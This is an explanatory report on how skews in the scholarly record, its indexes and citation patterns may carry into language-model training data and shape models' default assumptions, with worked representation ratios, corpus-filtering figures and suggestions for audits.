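# How skews in published research shape what AI models assume by default

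## How published research could shape what a model assumes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text that include published research. Some countries, languages and institutions publish far more research than others, the main research databases list their journals more readily, and researchers elsewhere cite their papers more often. A model trained on this literature might treat results and habits from the best-represented places as normal, and answer a question from Nairobi as though it came from Boston. Whether this happens is an empirical question with several steps. Even if a model does show this tilt, published research may not be the cause, because most of the text a model learns from is not research, and English-language web pages could produce much the same tilt on their own.

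### Indexes and citations

The scholarly record is all published research, whether or not any database lists it. Researchers mostly reach it through an index, a database that lists publications and often the citations between them. OpenAlex, an open index, collects publications from a wide range of sources, while Web of Science and Scopus select which journals to include. *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria*, published by Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, lists 28 criteria. Twenty-four concern editorial quality, and a journal that meets them gets into the broadest of the company's indexes. The other four concern impact, judged mainly by citation activity, and determine entry to the more selective indexes. Whatever language its articles are in, a journal must supply English titles and abstracts and print its references in Roman script. For the selective indexes,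 most of its authors should already have a discernible publication history in Web of Science, which presumably helps research communities whose work is already indexed.

A citation is a paper's reference to an earlier work. In principle, it means the author used something from that work. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, point out that evaluations of scientists, journals and countries rely on this assumption, and that many citations do not fit it. They report a survey of 17,154 citations across 15 fields in which 54% had little or no influence on the citing authors. A citation count is therefore a better measure of attention than of use, which matters when a model favours highly cited papers.

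Scientists and papers that already get attention also tend to attract more of it. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on interviews with Nobel laureates to argue that eminent scientists get disproportionate credit for their contributions, while unknown scientists get too little for comparable ones. He named the effect after the verse in Matthew's Gospel about giving to those who already have. Merton thought this was unfair to individuals, but he also proposed that a finding becomes more visible when a famous scientist introduces it. The term now also covers the tendency of well-cited papers to attract further citations. However, *Citation proximus* (2025) found that close ties in the collaboration network predicted citation best, followed closely by similarity of topic, and that prestige mattered mainly for the most highly cited papers.

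### How a model comes to know things

A language model uses a large set of numbers, its weights, to predict the next word or word fragment (a token) in a text. In pretraining, a program runs trillions of tokens, the pretraining corpus, through the model and keeps adjusting the weights to improve the predictions. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) explains that the expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to how often the fact occurs in the corpus. A rare finding produces few, scattered adjustments, and later adjustments from more common material can overwrite them.

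*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of developing one such model, built at the Allen Institute for AI. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6% of its pretraining tokens, and ordinary web pages supplied 76.1%. The crawler that gathered the PDFs did not bypass paywalls, and the filters kept only documents in English.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into one that answers questions. The Olmo 3 team used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one account in which pretraining teaches a model many personas and post-training selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant". If that is roughly right, a model's usual point of view may depend as much on who supplied the post-training examples as on anything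 in the journals.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone. In retrieval, software fetches documents and places them before the model while it answers. Supplying a local paper this way may not be enough to change the model's answer. Isabelle Augenstein (2026) reports in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that models often ignore supplied documents that conflict with what they learned in training. In her group's tests, documents were less able to override facts that change over time or that people dispute than facts that never change, which is the opposite of what one would want. The search step can also be skewed. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models with web search used less local and less diverse news than search engines did.

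### The default worldview

The answer to "How much notice must my landlord give me?" depends on the country. A prompt is underspecified when it leaves out something the answer depends on, as this one does, and a model that answers anyway fills in the missing detail itself. A model's default worldview is the set of findings, framings and norms it relies on in such cases. The term describes a pattern in the model's answers and does not require that the model believes anything.

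Findings are results that appear in a model's output as known facts, such as how far a drug lowers blood pressure. A tester can compare them with the literature to see whether evidence from some regions is missing.

Framings are harder to test because they can mislead without any false statement. One answer on child labour may treat it as a failure of law enforcement and another as a result of household poverty, and a fact-checker would pass both. The same is true of credit, or whose papers represent a field. Testing either requires a comparison. *Citing Less Critically* (2026), for example, compared the papers that models cited with those that humans cited for the same purpose, and the models' choices had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations.

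Norms are what an answer recommends or treats as the rule. The natural test is to ask a question that names no country and see which country's norms the answer uses. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) put 60 such questions about public rules and services to seven models in English and Chinese. *WildSEEK* (2026) has a scoring rule for answers that assume the United States. If nothing in the question points to that country, an answer loses the mark when it names the Food and Drug Administration as the authority or gives a dollar limit on insured deposits as if it applied everywhere. It keeps the mark if it prominently warns that the information is American.

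Norms also have the weakest connection to research. A model can learn from news, government pages and forums alone to assume that the Food and Drug Administration is the relevant regulator, so this kind of American default is poor evidence about published research.

### Five links, and where they break

The idea that skewed research skews models is really five claims joined end to end:

1. Record: some countries, languages or institutions have more weight in the scholarly record than a stated baseline would give them.
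2. Corpus: that skew survives into the pretraining corpus.
3. Recall: the model recalls the favoured work more easily.
4. Reliance: the model relies on that work when the prompt is open.
5. Harm: the answer harms or misleads someone.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be false while the others are true. In an invented example, highland farms grow 30% of the world's maize, but only 100 of the 1,000 published trials of nitrogen fertiliser were run there, and the other 900 were run on the prairies. The best rate was 150 kilograms per hectare in the prairie trials and 60 in the highland trials. A farm adviser in the highlands asks a chatbot how much nitrogen maize needs, without saying where the farms are, and the chatbot recommends 150 kilograms per hectare. The farmers then buy more fertiliser than their maize needs, and the excess washes into the river.

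Had highland researchers published 300 of the 1,000 trials, the record would match the maize and there would be no skew to pass on.

The way a corpus is collected can undo a skew in published research. Suppose the highland trials appeared mostly in free journals and the prairie trials mostly behind subscriptions. A crawler that stops at paywalls, as Olmo 3's did, might collect 80 highland trials and 190 prairie trials, so highland work would make up 30% of the trials in the corpus. But if the highland papers were in Spanish, Olmo 3's language filter would have removed them all.

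*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, separating what a model has stored from what it can recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts, meaning they could supply the missing word when given the original passage up to that point. But they failed on 25–33% when asked ordinary questions without room to reason first. Models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less reliably, and letting the models reason first recovered a good part of the loss. A model might therefore have stored the highland figure of 60 but recall it only when the question mentions highlands. These were encyclopedia facts, though, and the results may differ for research findings.

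Frequency also does not always determine what a model answers. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. Seventeen of the models clearly relied more on memory, and less on the false statement, for countries that people write about more. Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, did not show this effect. They suggest that a model trained on far more data may store even rare items firmly, or that their measure of frequency, taken from other text, did not match Qwen3's training data.

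The evidence from research references is also mixed. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references that ten models produced. The real ones had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, in fields where the median paper has 50 to 100. That looks like the Matthew effect. But *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), summing up earlier experiments, notes that country bias was weaker in models' output than in real citation patterns, or even slightly corrected. Models may therefore reproduce the skew toward highly cited papers but not the country bias.

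A model that can recall both maize figures won't necessarily rely on the wrong one. It could ask where the field is, or give both figures with the conditions for each. Testing reliance requires removing recall as a factor. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) does this by giving a model real papers, hiding the signs of prestige and limiting how many it may cite. Models from different companies still shared one set of preferences, which could be predicted from the papers' text alone. Domain experts given the same papers showed no such shared preference. The benchmark covers only one topic. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the phrasing of a question could shift a model's use of memorised answers by tens of percentage points, so a reliance result from one phrasing is fragile.

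And there may be no harm. The adviser might work on the prairie after all, or run a soil test before recommending anything.

### Three things called bias

The simplest skew is unequal volume, such as 900 trials on one topic and 100 on another. The difference may only reflect where the agronomists and the money are. In *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, Traag and Waltman (2022) reserve the word "bias" for unjustified direct causal effects, and add that whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that data cannot answer.

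It is still an open question how much of the inequality in citations between countries arises because some publish more than others. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) simulated citations by having language models act as authors choosing references. Citations between countries came out unequal mainly because the simulated authors were concentrated in a few countries, with no preference for papers from those countries. However, simulated authors are weak evidence about real ones. In *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 39.35 million publications from 2000 to 2022, accounting for distance and each city's publication output. They found that researchers in other countries still showed a steady preference for citing American work and under-cited Chinese work, though less so over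 time.

A group is under-represented only relative to a baseline. Its representation ratio is its share of a sample divided by its share of the baseline, so a ratio of 1 means its representation is proportional. The highlands grow 30% of the maize but have 10% of the trials, so their ratio is 0.33. If 10% of the world's maize researchers work in the highlands, the ratio against that baseline is 1. Both figures are correct, but neither means much unless the report names the baseline. In *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals*, Maddi, Maisonobe and Boukacem-Zeghmouri use a directory of 62,701 open-access publications as their baseline and apply the same formula to the indexes.

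A wrong answer for a particular user is a separate problem from under-representation and can occur without it. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, observe that if a group is 5% of the population, even a perfectly representative sample will probably produce a model that works less well for that group. So proportional data would not guarantee the highland adviser a good answer.

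### What an audit must deliver

Suresh and Guttag also tell a story about two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a similar problem with a model that underrates female job candidates. He also collects more data on women, but the model doesn't improve, because the problem comes from the human ratings it learned from.

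An audit of research skew therefore has to measure the skew against a stated baseline and measure the model's behaviour, recording the model version and exact prompts. It also has to test whether the skew causes the behaviour, because finding a skew and a matching behaviour shows only a correlation. The obvious test is to change the research text, in training or in retrieval, while holding the rest fixed, and see whether the answers change. In the maize case, adding highland trials to the corpus might fix a failure of recall, but it would do little if post-training had taught the model to give one confident number regardless of what it had learned.

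The last step is to justify a remedy, which takes an argument for what the default should be as well as a technique for changing it. A model that answered 60 kilograms to everyone would instead be wrong for users on the prairie. Pluralistic alignment, the attempt to design models for people with differing values and circumstances, starts from this difficulty.

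## Measuring the skew in the scholarly record

Nobody has a complete list of the world's published research, so every measurement of skew compares one incomplete list with another. Researchers usually measure an index such as Web of Science against the fullest list available.

Maddi and colleagues measured how many open-access journals, which anyone can read without paying, are listed in Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex. They used ROAD, a directory from the ISSN International Centre, which coordinates journals' serial numbers. Of ROAD's 62,701 active titles in May 2024, Web of Science listed 6,157 (about 10%), Scopus 7,351 (about 12%) and OpenAlex 34,217 (about 55%). Roughly 25,000 titles were in OpenAlex but in neither of the other two.

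These percentages probably understate coverage a little, because ROAD also includes conference proceedings, repositories and research blogs, which there is little reason to list in a journal index. Low coverage also doesn't necessarily mean skew, since an index that listed 10% of the journals from every country would be small but proportional.

### A worked ratio

Maddi and colleagues use Italy to illustrate their calculation. Italy has 7% of the titles in ROAD but only 1.6% of those in OpenAlex, so its representation ratio is 1.6 ÷ 7, or 0.23. The same ratio can be written another way:

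ratio = (share of the region's titles that the index lists) ÷ (share of all titles that the index lists)

This second form lets us calculate the share of journals listed from a ratio. OpenAlex lists 54.6% of ROAD overall, so a ratio of 0.23 means it lists about 12.5% of the Italian titles, or one in eight.

Oceania, here mostly Australia and New Zealand, has a very high ratio in the two selective indexes. The table gives its published ratios and what they imply. The last column shows the ratio a region would have if the index listed all its journals.

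| Index | Share of ROAD listed | Ratio for Oceania | Oceania's titles listed | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 9.8% | 4.30 | 42% | 10.2 |
| Scopus | 11.7% | 3.39 | 40% | 8.5 |
| OpenAlex | 54.6% | 1.46 | 80% | 1.8 |

OpenAlex looks far more balanced partly because of arithmetic. Once an index lists more than half of the baseline, no region's ratio can reach 2. There is no similar lower limit, so the regions that still have low ratios in OpenAlex are the more informative ones.

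Web of Science and Scopus over-represent journals from Oceania, North America and Europe and under-represent those from Africa and Asia. Africa and Asia also have ratios below 1 in OpenAlex, where Africa's is about as low as in Web of Science. OpenAlex lists 5.6 times as many ROAD titles as Web of Science, so with a similar ratio for Africa it also lists about 5.6 times as many African ones. Someone looking for a particular African journal is much more likely to find it in OpenAlex, but African journals make up no larger a share of the index. South American journals have a ratio above 1 in Scopus and OpenAlex and below 1 in Web of Science.

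Indonesia contributes more titles to ROAD than any other country, possibly because a 2019 law requires its universities to create open-access journals. This large share may lower the ratios for Indonesia and for Asia as a whole. It also shrinks every other country's share of ROAD, which raises their ratios. French journals have low ratios in all three indexes, and Maddi and colleagues suspect this may be because ROAD contains an unusually large number of them.

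### What to count, and against what

An older comparison, *The Journal Coverage of Web of Science and Scopus* (Mongeon and Paul-Hus, 2015), used a broader baseline, the Ulrich's directory, which includes subscription journals. Of the 63,013 active academic journals in Ulrich's in 2014, Web of Science listed 22% and Scopus 32%. Both indexes overrepresented English-language journals and, in every broad field, journals from the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

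The Netherlands is on that list largely because they assigned countries by the publisher's address, and Elsevier is Dutch. Dutch publishers had 6.8% of the journals in Web of Science, while authors in the Netherlands wrote 2.3% of the articles. China looks like a minor presence in world science by journal count, with 2.0% of the journals, but it was the second-largest producer of articles, with 13.7%.

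Even the article count leaves out much of China's research. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites official figures for 2023 showing that Chinese-language natural science journals published about 997,300 articles, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in journals in the Science Citation Index, one of the selective parts of Web of Science. More than half of the country's output in these fields was therefore in journals that the index barely covers.

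The skew also varies with a journal's business model. Diamond open-access journals charge neither authors nor readers, while most gold ones charge authors. *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science* (2024) found that diamond journals were more local in scope and less often English-only. High-income countries had the largest share of authorship in every domain and type of journal except diamond journals in the social sciences and humanities. Web of Science and Scopus covered open-access journals less well than OpenAlex did, so a study using only those two would tend to miss the journals where high-income countries dominate least.

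The choice of baseline determines which causes the ratio includes. With existing journals as the baseline, a low ratio points to the indexer's choices or collection methods. With all papers as the baseline, it also reflects where authors publish and in what language. A baseline of researchers adds funding, equipment and time to write, and a baseline of population adds whether a country has many universities. China had about 19% of the world's people in 2013, so its 13.7% of Web of Science articles gives a ratio of about 0.7 against population, but the index's coverage decisions do not account for all of that gap.

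But population may still be the right baseline for judging whether a model has learned enough about the places where its users live. Even if the few agronomists in a region have published their fair share, the model may have learned too little about farming there to help a local farmer.

### Where researchers work and where they collect data

Most of the country figures in this literature are based on authors' addresses, so a paper from a laboratory in Germany counts as German even if its data describe Ethiopia.

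In *Uneven evidence for a shared planet*, Hong (2026) and nine co-authors compared where researchers were based with where they sampled in 33,145 studies of past environments. Such studies use natural archives, such as lake mud or tree rings, to reconstruct old climates. Twenty-six countries had 89% of the publication credit and 81% of the sampling. The authors call the two patterns "nearly isomorphic", which is fair for the map as a whole, but the other countries' 11% share of the credit is little more than half their 19% share of the sampling.

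The two measures affect different parts of a model's default worldview. Sampling affects which places the model has findings about, while credit has more to do with framing, since the people who lead a study choose its questions and vocabulary.

The 26 countries have 57.5% of the world's population, so their ratio against population is 1.55 for credit and 1.41 for sampling. According to the abstract, they also produce this evidence roughly 28 times more intensively per head, but the credit shares give a ratio of only about 6 (89/57.5 divided by 11/42.5). The figure of 28 may compare typical countries instead of totals. Population is a poor baseline for this field because most of the ice that scientists drill is uninhabited. The distribution of environmental processes would be a better baseline, but it is much harder to measure.

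Hong and colleagues took sampling locations from abstracts, so they measured where research is led more reliably than where every sample came from. Their 33,145 records also came from Web of Science, so if a Kenyan team published a study of lake cores in a journal that Web of Science does not list, neither the team nor the lake is in those records.

### Who gets the citations

A country could publish a proportional share of papers and still get little attention for them. Measuring this requires an estimate of how many citations its papers would receive if nationality made no difference.

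In 2022 three researchers proposed citational lensing, a method that estimates this from the text of the papers. They used nearly 20 million papers published between 1980 and 2012 in about 150 fields. For each field and year, they counted how often each country's papers cited each other country's papers over the following five years. They used a topic model, which finds the phrases characteristic of a group of texts, to build a profile of each country's research from its abstracts. They measured how similar two countries' research was by calculating how much information is lost when one profile stands in for the other (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

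Citations and similarity have different units, so they converted both into standard deviations from the average for all pairs of countries and subtracted:

distortion = standardised citations − standardised similarity

If citations from Brazil to the United States are 3 standard deviations above average and the similarity between the two countries' research is 1 above, the distortion is +2. This means Brazilian authors cite American work more than expected from the overlap in subject. The distortion for the United States is the average of these values across all citing countries.

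The United States was by far the most over-cited country, and Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Japan were also over-cited. Most countries were under-cited, and the gap between the scientific core and other countries widened over the period. Countries rarely changed position, and their distortions in 2000 and 2012 had a correlation of 0.66. China was the main exception, moving from under-cited in the 1980s to over-cited in the 2000s.

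That last result seems to contradict the 2026 study by Wu, Huang and colleagues, which found that researchers elsewhere under-cited Chinese work. The likely reason is that Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each city publishes, whereas citational lensing starts from total citations, which rise when a country publishes more, even if nobody's opinion of it changes. The three researchers found that adjusting for the number of papers removed only 12.5% of the variation in distortion between countries. That supports the general pattern, but an effect that is modest on average could still be large for China, whose output grew so fast.

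The method also does not measure quality directly. Two papers can use the same phrases while one has a better experiment, and the better one ought to get more citations. The method shows that subject matter does not explain the difference in citations, but reputation, quality, money and access to journals still could.

Medical guidelines are a check on this, because their writers are supposed to search for good evidence instead of citing whatever they already know. Pallari, Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Lung cancer research and its citation on clinical practice guidelines*, compared 7,357 references in 77 guidelines with 73,214 lung cancer papers in Web of Science. The guidelines came from 15 countries in Europe and North America and from Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence. Each country's ratio uses its share of the papers from the same years as a baseline.

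| Country | Share of papers, 2009–13 | Share of guideline references, 2009–13 | Ratio, 2004–08 | Ratio, 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.5% | 31.9% | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| United Kingdom | 3.1% | 8.6% | 1.92 | 2.79 |
| Netherlands | 2.1% | 4.8% | 2.43 | 2.36 |
| Japan | 12.6% | 7.8% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| South Korea | 5.0% | 3.5% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| China | 16.8% | 5.7% | 0.27 | 0.34 |

American papers have the largest share of the references, but relative to output the British and Dutch do much better.

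*Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) misquotes the study as finding that the United States accounted for 30.6% of the guidelines' citations. That figure is the American share of lung cancer papers published in 2004–08, which the study used as a baseline. The American share of the guidelines' references from those years was 33.7%. The error matters because only comparing the two shares shows any over-representation, which was slight in those years.

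Some of the skew is a preference for domestic research. Norwegian guidelines cited Norwegian papers at 15 times their share of the field, and Lewison and Sullivan (2008), in *The impact of cancer research*, had earlier found British cancer guidelines citing British papers nearly three times as often as expected. A doctor in Oslo may have good reasons to want Norwegian data. Home preference doesn't fully explain China's low ratio, even though Pallari and colleagues had no guidelines from East Asia. They also calculated how often other countries' guidelines cited each country, which removes the home advantage. On that measure British papers had a ratio of 2.6, American ones 1.5 and French ones 1.0. Apart from China, only Finland, at 0.7, was clearly below 1, and China was far below Finland.

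Language does not explain the gap either, because more than 99% of the East Asian papers in Web of Science were in English. Two features of guidelines might account for some of it. They mostly cite clinical work, so a country that does more laboratory research will have a lower ratio. The papers they cite are also almost ten years old on average, so they may miss much of the recent growth in China's share of lung cancer papers, which rose from 5% in 2004–08 to 33% in 2014–18. Pallari and colleagues suggest both a bias against research from the region and differences in how its doctors manage patients, but their data cannot separate the two.

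### Does selection track quality?

Defenders of selective indexes reasonably argue that a ratio of 1 is the wrong target. If good editing is more common in some countries than others, an index that selects for it should cover countries unevenly. ROAD's criteria for inclusion are much looser. When a law requires every university in a country to start journals, some of those journals will be poor, and listing them all would make an index less useful.

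OpenAlex offers a test of the defence because it doesn't screen journals. If editorial standards kept African journals out of Web of Science, Africa's ratio should be clearly better in OpenAlex, but it is about the same. Although some African journals may well fail Clarivate's criteria, something else must be keeping them out of OpenAlex, such as missing digital identifiers or websites that software can't easily read.

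Zhang and colleagues' study supports the same conclusion. They started from a list of 1,987 core Chinese journals that Peking University Library and its partners had selected, so the journals had already passed a screening in China. OpenAlex contained 37% of them. Coverage ranged from 70% of the biology journals to 8% of the literature journals, a gap that differences in editorial quality seem unlikely to explain.

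Another test is whether two selective indexes agree. If Web of Science and Scopus both selected journals for quality, they should mostly pick the same ones. For Brazilian journals in the natural sciences and engineering, Mongeon and Paul-Hus found that 37% of the titles in at least one index were in both, 31% were only in Web of Science and 32% were only in Scopus. Some disagreement is normal because quality is hard to judge, but disagreement on 63% of titles is a lot.

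The history of the indexes also suggests that they have not applied a fixed standard. In *Variations in Web of Science and Scopus Journal Coverage, Visibility and Prestige*, Asubiaro (2023) tracked journal numbers from 2001 to 2020. Between 2004 and 2005, the number of Spanish journals in Web of Science rose by 493% and the number of Brazilian ones by 477%, while the total rose by 36%. Journals could not have improved enough in one year to explain these increases, so the set of journals being counted must have changed. The American share of journals fell from 41% to 27% over the two decades, and the growth rates in Asubiaro's table imply that about six of those fourteen percentage points were lost between 2004 and 2005. Not all of the decline, then, reflects steady progress towards balance.

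Asubiaro also found that, from 2010, Chinese journals in Web of Science had a higher average impact factor (a measure of citations per article) than those of any other country. If a company hires few women and those few outperform the men, it may have held women to a higher standard. By the same reasoning, Chinese journals may have faced a higher bar for inclusion. The average doesn't prove this, because a few outstanding journals can raise it. Settling the question would require examining the journals that barely got in and those that barely missed.

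Editorial quality probably explains some of the skew in the selective indexes, but it can't explain all of it, and none of these studies gives the proportion. To test this directly, researchers could have editors from several regions score accepted and rejected journals without knowing which were which, then compare acceptance rates among journals with equal scores.

### When the index is wrong about what it contains

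All of these ratios depend on accurate records of where each paper is from and what language it is in. These records are often wrong for research from outside the English-speaking world.

Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, found that China's English-language output in OpenAlex caught up with that of the United States in 2011 and then collapsed, reaching a low point in 2016. Web of Science and Scopus show steady growth throughout. The过 discrepancy arose because CNKI, China's largest bibliographic database, supplied 60–70% of China's papers in OpenAlex from 2003 to 2011 but almost none by 2016, possibly because it restricted access from abroad. Zheng and colleagues also checked a sample of CNKI papers labelled as English and found that 99% were in Chinese. OpenAlex mislabelled them because it detects language from the title and abstract,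 which CNKI provides in English.

Zhang and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAlex had about 1.5 million articles from the core Chinese journals it covered, 24% of what those journals had published. It labelled 92% of these articles as English and 5% as Chinese. OpenAlex has since improved its language labels, so these figures better describe the data behind earlier studies than the current index. The error rate across all languages is lower. Céspedes and colleagues, whose results Zheng and colleagues summarise, checked 6,836 articles by hand and found that about 14.7% of the language labels were wrong and that English was overestimated. Software is not the only cause, because some journals publish the same article or abstract in several languages at once, as *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, points out.

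Missing affiliations also distort country counts. Only 44% of the Chinese articles were linked to an institution, so an analyst who counts papers by the country of the author's institution will miss the other 56%. The problem often starts before a record reaches OpenAlex. *Evaluating Multilingual Metadata Quality in Crossref* (2025) examined records at Crossref, the agency that registers identifiers for most Western journals, and found that non-English and multilingual records included affiliations less often than English ones.

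Reference lists are missing most often. OpenAlex had them for just 7% of the Chinese articles. Authors tend to cite work from their own country, so when the references in Chinese journals are missing, most of the lost citations are to Chinese papers. A citation count from this data would make Chinese research look neglected even if Chinese authors had cited it widely.

The last mistake is to use an index as its own baseline. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025) found that, of the records shared by Web of Science and OpenAlex, 99.3% were labelled English in Web of Science and 99.2% in OpenAlex. Those figures describe OpenAlex's overlap with Web of Science, which is selective and mostly English. In the December 2024 counts reported in *Sorting the Babble in Babel* (2025), about 73% of OpenAlex as a whole was in English, and the true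 share is probably lower given the labelling errors. Among records that include an abstract, the share is 83%. An analyst whose method needs abstracts, as citational lensing does, therefore starts with a more English sample.

Pallari and colleagues compared guideline references with papers in Web of Science, so their baseline is missing most lung cancer trials in Chinese-language journals. Adding those trials would lower China's ratio further unless the guidelines also cited them. Language labels can also cause problems outside bibliometrics. OpenAlex labelled only 394 of the papers common to both indexes as Chinese, so a developer who used that label to find Chinese research for a training corpus would have missed nearly all of it.

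## Tracing the record into the training data

A paper can be in every index and still never enter a model's training data. Its publisher has to put it online as a file that software can open, the website has to let a crawler copy it, and a program has to turn the PDF into plain text. The model's developers then filter the text for language and quality, remove duplicates, and decide how often the remaining text appears in training. Outsiders can follow these steps only when developers publish their corpora, so most of the evidence comes from open models and research datasets, not commercial chatbots.

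### From journal to text file

Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *SciLaD*, counted the papers lost at the start of the process. They began with Unpaywall, a database of legal free copies of papers. It identifies papers by DOI, a code that publishers register, so journals that don't register DOIs are missing. The snapshot they used had links to 37.5 million PDFs, all supposedly open access, but they could download only 31.7 million. The other 15% failed because of incomplete links, restrictive landing pages and similar problems. An auditor can repeat this step for a sample of journals from each country and see which journals' links fail.

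Old and scanned papers drop out next. The software that Foppiano and colleagues used reads the text layer of a PDF, so it extracts nothing from a scan without one. Poor text-recognition software garbled the text layer of other scans, and a later filter removed many of them. The simplest check is to open a few dozen PDFs from each region and try to copy a paragraph.

Developers can avoid both problems by taking papers in bulk from a repository such as arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science) or PubMed Central (medicine and biology), but this doesn't help with fields such as history or agricultural economics. Semantic Scholar, a search engine run by the Allen Institute for AI, covers all fields but has the full text of relatively few papers. Lo, Wang and colleagues (2019) used it to build *S2ORC*, a corpus of 81.1 million English-language papers. They had PDFs for 28.9 million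 of these but released the full text of only 8.1 million (28%), because the rest were not open access.

Some developers also require an open licence. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of about two trillion tokens that anyone may legally reuse. They took most of its scientific papers from OpenAlex, keeping only those in the public domain or under one of two Creative Commons licences that allow commercial reuse. This excludes free papers with a non-commercial licence and papers whose licence OpenAlex does not record. Missing licences are common; Foppiano and colleagues could not identify one for 54% of their documents. Because OpenAlex has a licence field, an auditor can calculate what share of each country's papers would meet these licence terms.

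Olmo 3's crawler followed websites' instructions to crawlers and stopped at paywalls. It collected 238 million PDFs, and Ettinger and colleagues report how many remained after each later step.

| Step | PDFs left (millions) | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 238 | – |
| English and spam filters, text extraction | 160 | 33% |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 156 | 2.3% |
| Removal of personal data | 148 | 4.9% |
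| Rules on tables, numbers and remaining non-English text | 108 | 27% |

One rule in the last row could matter a good deal for applied research. The team removed any document that was more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, presumably because such text is hard to learn from. A report on a fertiliser trial may be mostly yield tables, in which case it would be removed even if it were in English and free to download. An auditor could find out how often this happens by running the rule on a set of trial reports from each region.

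### Language

Lo and colleagues kept only English papers because this reduced errors in their PDF software. The filter removed 15.2 million papers, about 16% of those remaining at that stage. An earlier filter had removed 80 million records with almost no text, whatever their language, so the 16% understates how much non-English research was missing.

Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, applied their language filter much earlier. They drew 10 million records at random from the Open Academic Graph, a large public index, kept the journal and conference papers, and then removed those that a language detector did not classify as English. This filter removed 48% of the journal and conference papers. Some of these were probably English papers that the detector misclassified because their titles were short. Even so, the difference between 16% and 48% shows that an auditor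 should measure the loss on the full list of papers, before other filters change it.

The strictness of the language detector also matters. Lo and colleagues required 90% confidence that a paper was in English, while Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, required only 60%. A paper with abstracts in both English and Portuguese might pass at 60% but fail at 90%. SciTBERT, a family of small models for searching and classifying scientific text, is trained on abstracts and full texts from Semantic Scholar. Using abstracts lets in some research written in other languages. A Spanish article's English abstract can pass the filter, for example, though the model then learns the main finding without the methods or local detail.

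A corpus can be mostly English even when no filter selects for English. Langlais and colleagues set out to include many languages, but nearly 85% of the documents in their open-science collection are in English. In OpenAlex, which the collection draws on, about 73% of works were in English in late 2024, so the non-English share fell from roughly 27% to 15%. Licences, missing PDF links and the papers the team added directly from arXiv may account for some of this fall. The real fall is probably larger, because labelling errors in OpenAlex understate its non-English share.

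### Quality filters

Meta used a citation measure to filter papers out of the training data for Galactica, a science model it built in 2022. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, explain that they calculated an approximate impact factor for each journal in their Semantic Scholar data, based on the number of papers and the citations those papers had received, and dropped every journal that scored below 1. A journal with 200 papers and 190 citations would have lost all 200 papers, even if one of them had 50 citations. They also dropped non-English papers and, citing quality concerns, entire fields, including economics, geography, psychology and sociology.

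The impact rule most disadvantages journals whose citations the database mostly misses, as OpenAlex does with Chinese research. Dropping the social sciences probably also worsened the skew, because diamond journals in those fields are among the least dominated by high-income countries.

Still, the rule applied only to full texts from Semantic Scholar, which supplied 18 billion of Galactica's 88 billion tokens of papers, about 20%. Papers from arXiv and PubMed Central supplied another 58 billion, and Taylor and colleagues describe no impact rule for those. An auditor with the journal list could recompute the scores and compare failure rates by country.

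Newer filters mostly judge the text itself. The developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, kept only the 10% of web pages that a classifier ranked highest, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The Olmo 3 team trained its web classifier on examples of good text, mostly exchanges with AI assistants and answers from a Reddit forum that explains things simply. Formal articles resemble neither, whether they are on a small journal's website or a large publisher's, so it is hard to guess how this filter affects different countries without scoring matched articles from each. In pretraining, Olmo 3's science PDFs only had to pass the simpler rules in the table above.

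Foppiano and colleagues applied general text-quality rules and removed duplicates, which together reduced about 20 million English articles to 11 million. This loss was much larger than the one at the download stage.

### Duplicates and sampling weight

Removing duplicates is mostly harmless for papers. Olmo 3's program looked for pairs of documents that were at least 75% alike, such as a preprint and the published version, and kept one of them. A translation of the same article would not count as a duplicate. An auditor can check for mistakes by looking for remaining copies of the papers removed at this step.

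The developers then decide how much of each source to use. The table's last column is the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix divided by the number available. A value below 1 means some of the text went unused, and a value above 1 means the model saw the text more than once on average.

| Source | Share of training tokens | Average times used |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Science PDFs | 13.6% | 0.83 |
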